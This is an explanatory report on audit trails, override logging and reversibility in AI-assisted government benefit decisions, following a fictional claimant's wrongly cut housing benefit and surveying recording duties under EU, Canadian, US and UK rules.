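# Audit trails, override records and reversibility in AI-assisted government decisions

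## How an AI-assisted decision is made and who needs a record of it

An AI-assisted government decision is one that an official makes after seeing the output of an artificial intelligence system. Public bodies make such decisions about benefits, visas, child protection and policing. The output, called a *recommendation* here, may be a score, a flag, a ranking, a summary, a draft or a proposed outcome. The *reviewer* is the official who sees the recommendation and decides, or who checks the decision afterwards. An *audit trail* links the records of individual decisions with the records of changes to the system, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. People affected by a decision need that trail to challenge the decision, and agencies need it to find and undo their own mistakes.

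Much of the public reassurance about these systems is that an official makes the decision. In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing an AI model that helps select claims for review in Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit. The department said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A claimant who doubts this can check it only against a record, and the most useful part of the record may be missing. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between: who applied which rule, to which material and with what limits. Brandes wrote about dataset labels, image releases and clinical-trial registries, and gives no count of how often the step goes missing, but it can also go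 missing in a benefits office.

### One decision from start to finish

The example throughout is a fictional housing-benefit agency. Each month, its AI system makes 10,000 recommendations, each on whether to continue, reduce or stop a household's payments, and a caseworker makes every decision. One claimant, Dana Pryce, cleans hotel rooms on shifts that change from week to week. She earns about €730 a month and receives €420 in housing benefit. Her April wages arrived late, on 2 May, and her May wages arrived on 30 May. The system added the two together, treated the €1,460 total as a doubling of her income, and recommended cutting her benefit to €180. A caseworker accepted the recommendation.

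In April 2026 the minister Stephen Timms said in a written parliamentary answer that the DWP's system automatically catches and corrects most cases where Universal Credit claimants receive two sets of monthly earnings in one assessment period (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2026). He said the system misses a small number, usually where pay is irregular or employers report it in varying ways, and staff then have to step in.

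The decision on Pryce's claim began before anyone opened her file. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. They base this broad view on English administrative law, which generally considers how a public body reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. During model building, someone at the agency or its supplier chose to count income by when claimants received it rather than when they earned it. If nobody recorded that choice, the cut will later look like one caseworker's mistake. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead in this way, by suggesting that the problem lies elsewhere.

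Pryce had written on her application form the previous autumn that her hours and pay dates varied, but the form went into a document store that the model does not use. On 3 June the system fetched her May pay from the tax authority. When an employer corrects a pay figure, the new figure replaces the old one, so an agency that keeps only a link to the current figure cannot show in August which figures the system used in June.

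The next day the system produced its recommendation. The caseworker's screen showed the word "reduce", the new amount and the phrase "earnings increased"; the two pay dates were on a second screen. Without a record, the agency cannot later tell which version of the model ran or what the caseworker saw. Errors can be harder to spot in a prose recommendation than in a number. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, described a social worker who had Copilot, an AI assistant, summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and she caught the error only because she read it. An agency that files only the finished care plan has no record of the bad summary, so it has no warning that similar errors may follow.

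On 9 June the caseworker clicked "accept". The agency tells caseworkers in its manual to check pay dates whenever earnings jump, but that doesn't show that this caseworker did so. Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential to record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. If the agency records nothing here, nobody can find out later whether the caseworker looked at the second screen, since the caseworker will have handled several hundred more cases by then and will not remember.

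The agency posted a letter on 10 June telling Pryce that her income had risen and that she would receive €180 from 1 July. The agency should be able to produce that letter word for word. The time limit for an appeal may run from the letter's date, and the wording determines what Pryce could have known to dispute.

The cut took effect on 1 July. The agency also passed the new income figure to the city's heating-allowance scheme, which cut her allowance as well. Cobbe and colleagues want records of such cascading consequences. Without them, the agency may restore the housing benefit but leave the second cut in place.

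On 8 July Pryce rang to say that the two payments in May covered two months' work. Her call began a *contestation*, meaning any challenge by the affected person through internal review, appeal, complaint or court. If the agency corrects her award and repays her but doesn't record what caused the error, the next claimant whose wages are paid late will get the same cut.

### The log, the decision record and the reasons

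Officials and engineers often mean different things by "the record" of a case like Pryce's. An engineer may mean the *log*, the list of time-stamped events that a system writes automatically. Pryce's log might show that a user opened the case at 14:02:11 and accepted the recommendation 38 seconds later under reason code 07. Such entries are good evidence of the order of events but weak evidence of why people acted as they did.

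A recorded reason can be weak evidence of why an application was declined, as a case from New Zealand shows. The news outlet 1News obtained documents in which the Ministry of Social Development had recorded thousands of food-grant applications over six years as declined because food was "not an essential need". *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) relays the ministry's explanation that staff had picked the wrong decline code and that the refusals themselves were not necessarily wrong. Anyone reading the code would have taken it as the reason for the refusal.

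The *decision record* is everything the agency keeps about one decision: the inputs, the recommendation, what the reviewer saw and did, the reasons and the outcome. A log can supply part of this, but it includes the reviewer's reasons only if the reviewer enters them, and the time of entry matters. Brandes points out that American courts distrust reasons an agency offers after the decision, and that a reader cannot tell an accurate late record from a rationalisation.

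Brandes also adopts a distinction from Cobbe's work on English law between explaining how a decision came about and giving reasons for it. "The model sums all pay received in the month" explains how the recommendation to cut Pryce's benefit arose, while "Her income has doubled" is a reason for the cut. That reason is false, but Pryce can point this out only if she sees it.

Pryce receives a third text, the *reasons given to the claimant*, which is shorter than the decision record and in plain language. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, a decision-maker may edit the reasons so that the recipient can follow them, but users must not be able to alter the audit trail. The reasons can leave out a complex calculation as long as the audit trail contains every element of it and the agency supplies it on request. A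 printout of the outcome alone does not count as reasons.

Brandes states that a record can be sufficient even when the decision was wrong, and that such a record allows a reviewer to find the error. Pryce's record would contain two pay dates four weeks apart and a rule that did not account for them.

### Override, disagreement and reversal

A reviewer's decision is an *acceptance* if it follows the recommendation and an *override* if it departs from it. An override is *corrective* only if the recommendation was wrong, which may take months to establish. The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations reviewers decided on. If the agency's caseworkers override 500 of the 10,000 recommendations they decide on in a month, the rate is 5%.

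*Reviewer disagreement* is a broader term that covers both a reviewer who departs from the system and two reviewers who reach different results on the same case. In a *blind re-decision*, a second caseworker decides a case without seeing the recommendation or the first result. If the agency picks Pryce's case for one and the second caseworker leaves her benefit at €420, the two officials disagree, but there is no override because the first caseworker accepted the recommendation.

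*Reversal* means undoing a decision and, as far as possible, its effects. If the caseworker had overridden the cut on 9 June, there would have been nothing to reverse. A new payslip or a court ruling may also lead to a reversal, even if everyone agrees about the evidence as it stood in June. The new decision can raise its own legal questions, such as whether a decision that a person substitutes for the system's is open to review on its merits. Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, raises this question in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026). An agency that stores all these events in a single field marked "changed" cannot later tell whether a caseworker stopped an error or an appeal panel corrected it afterwards.

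### Why "a human decided" settles little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. People overlook signs of error, or they believe the system's judgment is better than their own. Researchers documented the bias in aviation well before current AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions too, where its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that its technical, psychological, social and organisational causes interact, which makes it hard to combat. It is also hard to prove, because that requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Pryce's caseworker had the contrary evidence one screen away, but nobody can tell from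 the click on "accept" whether the cause was automation bias, haste or a badly designed screen.

A human may be the decision-maker only in law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025) explains that Australian laws authorising automated decisions typically provide that the system's decision is "taken to be made by the nominated person". That person is usually a minister or someone senior in the agency, and need not have seen the case.

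A person who saw the case may still have added nothing to the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". For oversight to work, the operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override and intentions that fit the task. Staff on Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare recipients' declared income, lacked at least the last of these. They were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

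Less obvious pressures can have a similar effect. A person may keep formal authority while the system shifts their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility, according to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026). Caseworkers have the final say when they use Avola, a benefits tool, according to its entry in a public register of government algorithms. A hazard analysis in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of that safeguard, in which caseworkers come to regard Avola as simply implementing the law, stop questioning it, and wrongly deny someone a benefit. A citizen cannot rule this out from the register entry. They would need evidence of what the caseworker examined and why they agreed with the tool.

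### Five users and their questions

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum can question and judge it. Cobbe and colleagues build on this account and emphasise that different forums need different information. The record of Pryce's case has five likely users.

| User | Question | What would answer it |
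|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Why did my benefit fall, and what can I dispute? | A plain letter giving the income figure and the two payments behind it |
| Appeal body | Was this decision sound on the material available at the time? | The pay data as of 3 June, the rule, the caseworker's view and reasons |
| Auditor | Did the agency follow its rules in all its cases, and are the records complete? | Every decision record for the period, plus the history of changes to the system |
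| Manager | Where are errors gathering? | Counts of overrides, challenges and reversals by office, rule and type of claimant |
| Developer | Which input led to the wrong output, and would the next version repeat it? | Exact input values, the model version and a confirmed correct result |

The developer may work for the agency or for a vendor. EU law calls whoever supplies an AI system the *provider* and whoever uses it, here the agency, the *deployer*.

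A record that meets the needs of one of these users can be useless to another. Pryce's letter may contain all she needs, but an auditor with a box of such letters cannot tell whether some are missing. The developer's extract, with names and correspondence removed, lets an engineer reproduce the misread wages but doesn't show an appeal body what the caseworker considered. A manager can miss a failure even when every file is in order. The DWP justified a tool for flagging housing-benefit claims with a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases involved a wrong payment. The campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained data on three years of use and reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that the tool had wrongly flagged some 200,000 people and that about £4.4 million had been spent on pointless checks. In each of those cases,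 the file records that a caseworker checked a claim and found nothing wrong, so the pattern is visible only when someone links flags to results across thousands of cases.

Different readers need different information about a decision. Cobbe and colleagues ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum receiving it. They describe a "transparency paradox", in which too much information, or information in the wrong form, hides what matters, sometimes deliberately. Recording indiscriminately also exposes private details about the people concerned. The housing agency can meet these needs by keeping one set of linked facts and preparing separate views of it: a page for Pryce, the full file for the appeal body, and the pay figures without her name for the developer.

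## Working out which recording duties apply

The law rarely requires an agency to keep all the records that Pryce, her appeal body and an auditor would want. The EU, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom all require public bodies to record some information about the AI systems they use, but most of these duties cover how the system runs, what risks it carries and who oversees it. General administrative law largely determines whether an agency must also record why a caseworker accepted a particular recommendation.

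### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies most of its recording duties to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The annex also covers visa and asylum assessments and several police uses, but does not name child protection. The system at Pryce's agency recommends benefit cuts, so it falls within the list. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people. Automated evaluation of a household's finances is likely to count as profiling.

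Article 12 sets a requirement for a high-risk system's capabilities, which is that it must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. For most systems, the article does not specify which fields to log. One vendor might log the model version, the output and the time, while another might also log every pay figure. Both could argue that they complied, but only the second log would show that the system had added together two payments to Pryce.

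The article sets an itemised minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a watchlist. Those systems must be able to log when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The list doesn't include those people's reasons. Article 26 also requires police to document each retrospective biometric search in the relevant case file. The Act has no similar rule for documenting individual benefits cases.

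None of these articles expressly requires anyone to log overrides. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency could meet both requirements and still have no record of how often its caseworkers overrode the system's outputs.

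Article 12 can reasonably be read as covering overrides indirectly. If caseworkers keep rejecting recommendations to cut shift workers' benefits, those rejections are relevant to monitoring the system, which is one of the purposes the log must serve. But the article concerns events that the system records automatically, and a caseworker may enter the final decision in separate case-management software. The legislators also explicitly required information about human checks in the biometric list, so they may have left it out elsewhere deliberately. Because the text supports both readings, an agency that wants override data should require it in the vendor's contract.

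Advisers and regulators go further than the Act's wording. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides, and use patterns of disagreement to update training, models and rules. In a checklist for the EU's own institutions, the EDPS (2026) asks them to define human oversight clearly, document it properly, and use more formal processes where the risk to people is high. Neither document creates a duty for a national housing agency, but an auditor can use both as standards when assessing one.

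Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the vendor hosts the housing system, it alone may control the logs, and the agency will need a contractual right to obtain them. The system produced Pryce's recommendation on 4 June, so the six-month minimum would end in early December. A claimant who discovered the same error the following spring might find that the log had been deleted. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator could therefore still learn how the model was supposed to treat wages, but not how it treated that claimant's wages.

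#### When the duties begin

These duties do not yet apply to Pryce's agency. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). None of the eight changes the law firm highlights alters what a system must log.

Systems placed on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, but public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Orrick describes this deadline as covering any type of AI system intended for public authorities, but Article 111 of the original Act applies it only to high-risk systems already on the market. If Pryce's agency buys a replacement in 2028, that system must comply from the start. If the agency keeps its present system unchanged, it has until August 2030,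 but if the vendor substantially redesigns the model in 2028, the duties apply then. The agency therefore has some reason to delay a redesign, even one that would fix the wage error.

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems in general, while the European document prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Both were drafts in 2025, so an agency should check their current status before citing either in a contract. A provider that follows a European harmonised standard has a legal presumption of conformity, but only once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Orrick notes that delays in producing the standards contributed to the later deadline.

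### Canada's directive and its scoring system

Canada regulates its federal departments through an internal policy, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to about 97 institutions and covers systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020, as well as older systems that have changed significantly since then. It does not cover provincial housing offices or the Canada Revenue Agency.

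The directive also covers systems that give an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. It does not cover systems that only automate calculations or apply rules set out in legislation without replacing judgment. Pryce's case shows how hard that line can be to draw. The system added up two payments, which a department might describe as a calculation. It also relied on someone's decision that pay belongs to the month in which it arrives, and it turned the total into a recommendation to cut her benefit. The guide lists recommending approval or denial of a benefit as an example of what is in scope.

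The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments to document the decisions of automated systems, but did not mention overrides or list the fields of a decision record. It referred departments to the general rules on government information for those fields. These rules are now in the Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital*, which replaced an earlier directive on recordkeeping in April 2020.

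*Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from the Government of Canada, went further. Its new subsection 6.3.3 required departments to record client complaints, unforeseen effects, and cases where a person overrode the system's decision or assessment. Subsection 6.3.3.1 required them to use those findings to identify problems and take corrective action. Without this second requirement, a department could collect override records for years and never act on them. The draft also extended the existing duty to document decisions to include a system's assessments, which would cover the recommendation as well as the outcome.

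The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the changes in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* mentions better testing and monitoring and stronger accountability for senior officials, but not overrides. The numbering also changed between the draft and the final text. Peer review was 6.3.6 in the draft but is 6.3.7 in the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The draft is therefore not good evidence of what departments must now do, and anyone who relies on the override duty should take its wording and number from the directive in force.

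#### How a missing audit trail affects the score

Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the project at one of four impact levels. Some of the directive's requirements are stricter at higher levels. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The mitigation questions include whether the department has an audit trail and whether it logs overrides.

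A project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its risk score, while one that earns less gets no deduction. The threshold is 61.6 points. Suppose a benefits tool scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". With 61 mitigation points it stays at Level III, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it at Level II, "moderate impact".

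The drop can matter because, under the 2023 version of the directive, a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while a system could decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. But the deduction lowers the level only for projects that start fairly close to a boundary. For example, a project with 70% of the risk points falls to 59.5% and remains at Level III.

A department without an audit trail therefore loses points, but the scoring does not prevent it from launching the system. The 37 questions on "de-risking and mitigation", which include those on audit trails, are worth 67 points, or slightly under two points each on average. A project can lose 15 of the 77 mitigation points and still qualify for the deduction. A department with good answers elsewhere could therefore have no process for logging overrides and end up with the same impact level. A department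 already well below the threshold would also see no change. Even with a good score, a department without an audit trail could breach the directive's separate duty to document decisions.

The questionnaire relies on the department's own answers. If an answer is unknown, the department must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but not for risk questions, where a department that does not know whether a decision can be reversed gets the same score as if it could be.

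Peer review partly checks the department's answers. Projects at Level II or above need at least one outside expert, and Level IV projects need at least two. The experts compare the answers with the department's documents, and the suggested material for them includes audit trails. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live, so the experts can examine how the department plans to record overrides but usually not whether caseworkers record them.

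### The United States

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued on 3 April 2025. It sets minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The areas it covers include access to government benefits and services.

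Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system's performance, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put these practices in place and document that they had done so. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies must also publish summaries of their waivers and an annual inventory of their AI uses, so outsiders can see which systems an agency classes as high-impact and which it has excused from the rules.

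These documents describe systems rather than individual decisions. M-25-21 does not expressly require an agency to log each override or record what an official saw before deciding. Monitoring and appeals would be hard to run without some of this information, but the agency chooses what to collect. An agency might report that it monitors a benefits tool every quarter and still be unable to show why a particular claimant lost money. Federal records law separately requires agencies to document their decisions adequately, whether or not they used AI.

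The memorandum also does not cover state and local bodies, which run many of the country's benefit programmes. Some states have passed their own laws. Connecticut's Public Act 23-16 (2023) requires an annual inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Each entry gives the system's name and vendor, describes what it does, and states whether the agency used it to make, inform or materially support a decision. It must also state whether the system had an impact assessment before it came into use. A Connecticut claimant could learn from the inventory that an AI system supports benefit decisions, but would need the case file to find out what the system recommended in their case.

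### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute. Its most specific rules are in data protection law, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, states in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* that all of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

Which recording duties apply depends largely on whether a decision is solely automated. Under the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Before the Act, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the law banned such decisions if they had legal or similarly significant effects, apart from three exceptions. The law now permits them by default but still restricts those that use special categories of data,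 such as health information. A housing agency that considers a claimant's disability could still face those restrictions.

In return, the organisation must give people information about the decision and allow them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. "Intervention" means that a person reviews a solely automated decision afterwards and can change it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this from the human involvement that takes a decision outside the rules.

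If Pryce lived in Britain, her agency would probably argue that these safeguards did not apply because a caseworker had made the decision. She could reply that the caseworker had only clicked "accept". The law does not expressly require the agency to log acceptances or overrides, but data protection law does require it to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If the agency cannot show what the caseworker looked at, or that caseworkers ever depart from the system's recommendations, it will struggle to prove that the caseworker's involvement was meaningful.

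How much human involvement is enough is still partly unsettled, and the Secretary of State can define it in regulations. The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026, according to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. An agency designing its records now would be wise to keep more than a username and a timestamp.

Many decisions with real human involvement will still be subject to human review and transparency obligations under wider data protection law or rules specific to the public sector, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local-government innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths. The report adds that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

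General public law also gives public bodies strong reasons to keep records. In judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, the body has a duty of candour, which requires it to explain frankly how it reached its decision. Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this equality duty when it used live facial recognition, because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept as an excuse that the vendor had kept its training data confidential. The duty is to make proper enquiries, and a public body that kept no record of its enquiries would have difficulty proving it had made them.

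Government policy, rather than statute, also requires central government departments to publish descriptions of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The policy does not bind local councils, which administer housing benefit in Britain.

| Regime | Main recording duty | Are overrides covered? | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems must be able to log relevant events; provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Not expressly; arguably where relevant to monitoring | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2030 at the latest for high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities |
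| Canada, federal directive | Document automated decisions; complete and publish an impact assessment | Expressly in the November 2024 draft; check the directive in force for the final wording | Systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020; latest amendments made on 24 June 2025 |
| United States, M-25-21 | Document testing, impact assessment, monitoring, oversight and appeals for high-impact AI | Not expressly | 3 April 2026 |
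| Connecticut, Public Act 23-16 | Annual inventory of state agencies' AI systems | No | First inventory due by 31 December 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Demonstrate compliance with data protection law; explain decisions candidly in judicial review | Not expressly, but they can help to show meaningful human involvement | 2025 Act's data protection provisions now in force; general public law already applies |

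## Deciding what each decision record must contain

None of these laws lists the fields a benefits decision record must contain, so Pryce's agency has to write its own list. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a good starting point, because much of its section 12, on procedural fairness, concerns the audit trail. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), published on GCcollab, a Canadian government collaboration site, gives the wording as of spring 2025. A department must say whether its audit trail traces the legislative authority for a decision, captures every recommendation the system makes, identifies the exact version of the system behind each decision, and shows who the authorised decision-maker is. It must also say whether it logs overrides and changes to the model, and whether the trail holds information that could help explain a decision.

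These audit-trail questions are more about the system than the official. They don't cover what the caseworker saw on the screen, why the caseworker agreed with the system, or what the agency wrote to the claimant, and a usable record needs fields for those too.

### What each field is for

A *case identifier* links all the agency's records of one decision. It should identify the decision as well as the claimant, because Pryce's benefit may change several times a year and an appeal body needs to know which change is in dispute. Without it, staff have to match pay data, recommendations and letters by name and date, and will sometimes match them wrongly.

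The *legal authority* is the provision that allows the agency to make the decision. Canadian departments must also say whether they have linked each key decision point in the system's logic to legislation, policy or procedure. Making those links might have exposed the fault in Pryce's case before launch. Suppose the regulations base her award on "income for the month". The developers chose to count pay by the date it arrived. To cite a legal basis for that choice, they would have had to decide whether April's wages, paid in May, are income for May.

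*Input values* must be copies of the figures as they stood when the system ran, because the originals may change. The *source* of each value shows who has to correct it if it is wrong. Both of Pryce's pay figures were right and the error was in adding them together, so an agency that recorded the source would not waste a month querying her employer.

The record should also list relevant information that the agency held but the system did not use. Canadian departments must say whether the system takes account of everything the client provided. Pryce's agency would have to answer no, since the model never used the form on which she wrote that her pay dates varied. Cobbe and colleagues explain that English administrative law requires decision-makers to consider all relevant information and disregard anything irrelevant. A court can check this from the list of inputs, without understanding how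 the model works.

*Version numbers* show which system produced the recommendation. If the agency discovers the wage error in August, it needs these numbers to work out which other claimants the error affected. The model, the rules and any prompt need separate numbers, because a vendor may change one without the others. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI technical standard suggests that agencies log the system version and record who made each modification, under what authority and why.

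The *raw output* is what the model returned before other software rounded, ranked or reworded it, while the *displayed screen* is what the caseworker saw. Suppose the model returned "reduce" with a confidence of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the screen showed only "reduce". An auditor with the raw output alone would wrongly assume that the caseworker saw the confidence score. A score recomputed later may also differ from the one on the screen, as happened with a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Instead of keeping a screenshot of every case, the agency can save the version of the screen layout, the values that filled it and a list of the panels the caseworker opened.

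The *reviewer's identity and authority* show who decided and whether they had the power to do so. A username is not enough if staff share logins or if only supervisors may make some decisions. The *action* field should allow for more than "accept" and "reject", since a caseworker may change the amount or ask for a payslip first. The *reasons* field records why the caseworker took that action, and if it is empty, an appeal body has to guess or rely on an explanation that someone writes after the complaint arrives.

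Each record needs several entries for *times*. The system fetched Pryce's pay on 3 June and the caseworker decided on 9 June, so a reader may want to know whether new information arrived in between. The time between opening a case and deciding it is weak evidence of how long the caseworker spent reading the file, because one who takes 38 seconds may have read it an hour earlier in another window.

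The *notice* field holds the exact letter and the date it went out, so a reader can compare the reasons the agency gave Pryce with those on file. *Later changes* should be new entries that leave the old ones in place. If the agency restores her benefit by typing €420 over €180, anyone who opens the file in September will see no sign that the award ever changed.

### Pryce's record written out

The table shows how Pryce's record might look on the evening of 8 July, after her phone call. The last column gives the matching point from section 12 of the Canadian assessment, where there is one.

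| Field | Entry | Canadian question |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Claim HB-20417, decision 6 | None |
| Legal authority | Housing Benefit Regulations, regulation 12: the award depends on "income for the month" | Legislative authority |
| Key decision point | Rule INC-04 counts all pay that arrives in a calendar month; no legal provision cited | Link between system logic and law |
| Input values | Pay of €730 on 2 May and €730 on 30 May; current award €420 | Information to help explain the decision |
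| Sources | Pay: tax authority, 3 June 2026, 02:10. Award: agency's payment system, same time | None |
| Information the system did not use | Application form, October 2025: "my hours and pay dates vary" | Use of all the client's information |
| Versions | Model 3.2, rule set 41, screen layout 9 | System version |
| System changes | Link to change log; INC-04 has not changed since launch | Log of changes |
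| Raw output | 4 June, 06:15: reduce to €180, confidence 0.58 | Capture of all recommendations |
| Displayed screen | "Reduce", "€180", "earnings increased". The caseworker did not open the second screen, with the pay dates | None |
| Reviewer | Caseworker 218, who may cut awards by up to €300 a month | Authorised decision-maker |
| Action | Acceptance without changes. Opened the case on 9 June at 14:02:11, accepted at 14:02:49 | Log of overrides (none here) |
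| Reasons | Code 07, earnings increased. "Her income has doubled." | None |
| Notice | Letter of 10 June, full text attached: income has risen, €180 from 1 July | None |
| Effects | 1 July: payment falls to €180. Agency sends the income figure to the city's heating-allowance scheme, which cuts her allowance | None |
| Later changes | 8 July: Pryce rings to say that the two payments covered two months' work. Challenge open | None |

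An appeal officer could find the likely error within minutes by comparing the two pay dates with rule INC-04. The officer could also see that the caseworker never opened the screen with the dates, but not why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) acknowledge in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that an audit trail can establish the order of events, but not that one event caused another. To learn why the caseworker never opened the screen, the agency still has to talk to them.

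Software can fill in nearly all of this record. The caseworker enters the action and the reason, and whoever answers the phone in July records the call.

### Records from before the first decision

The agency also needs a record of how rule INC-04 came about. Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process *reviewable* if its records allow an outsider to assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. At the commissioning stage, that means recording what the agency wanted the system to do and why, which older process it replaced, what impact assessments found and what the contract required.

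Those papers can explain errors that look like accidents. If the agency commissioned its system to reduce overpayments and tested it only on overpayments, nobody would have measured how often it wrongly cut an award. An auditor could see from 10,000 individual records that the wage error survived until launch, but would need the test plan to understand why.

The contract also determines whether the agency can obtain the vendor's records. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected as intellectual property. They recommend that agencies make sure they can audit suppliers or compel them to provide information.

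During design, developers often use a *proxy*, something they can measure in place of something they can't. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of using a student's grade average as a proxy for success. Pryce's agency uses pay received in a month as a proxy for pay earned in that month. This works for salaried staff but not for people whose wages arrive late. If a two-line design note had explained this, caseworkers would have known where to be careful.

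Choices about fairness also need a record, because reasonable people may dispute them. Critics of an American tool for predicting reoffending found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people as medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white people. The developer replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Cobbe and colleagues note that these two definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so a developer has to choose between them. The public cannot debate that choice unless someone records it.

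Such information is often missing because the people building or running a system didn't think to record it, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". Fixing this takes little work, because the agency needs only one set of design papers for each version of the system. The version number in Pryce's record then shows which set applies.

### What language models and agents add

A *large language model* writes text in response to a *prompt*, which contains instructions and usually some material to work on. Its output depends on more things than a conventional score does, and they can change without anyone changing the model. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording the model version, the prompt template, the settings that control the length and variety of answers, the sources the model can search, the tools it can use and any safety filters.

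They illustrate the need with an imagined bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank has to find out which model, prompt and settings were live when the customer asked, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads.

Suppose Pryce's agency gives its caseworkers a language model that summarises each claimant's correspondence. The prompt template would show that the model was told to "summarise changes in circumstances", but not which letters it received. The agency therefore needs to keep the complete prompt as sent, including the letters or fixed copies of them. If the software also searches the benefits manual and adds relevant passages, the record should contain those passages rather than just a link to the manual,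 which may have changed by August.

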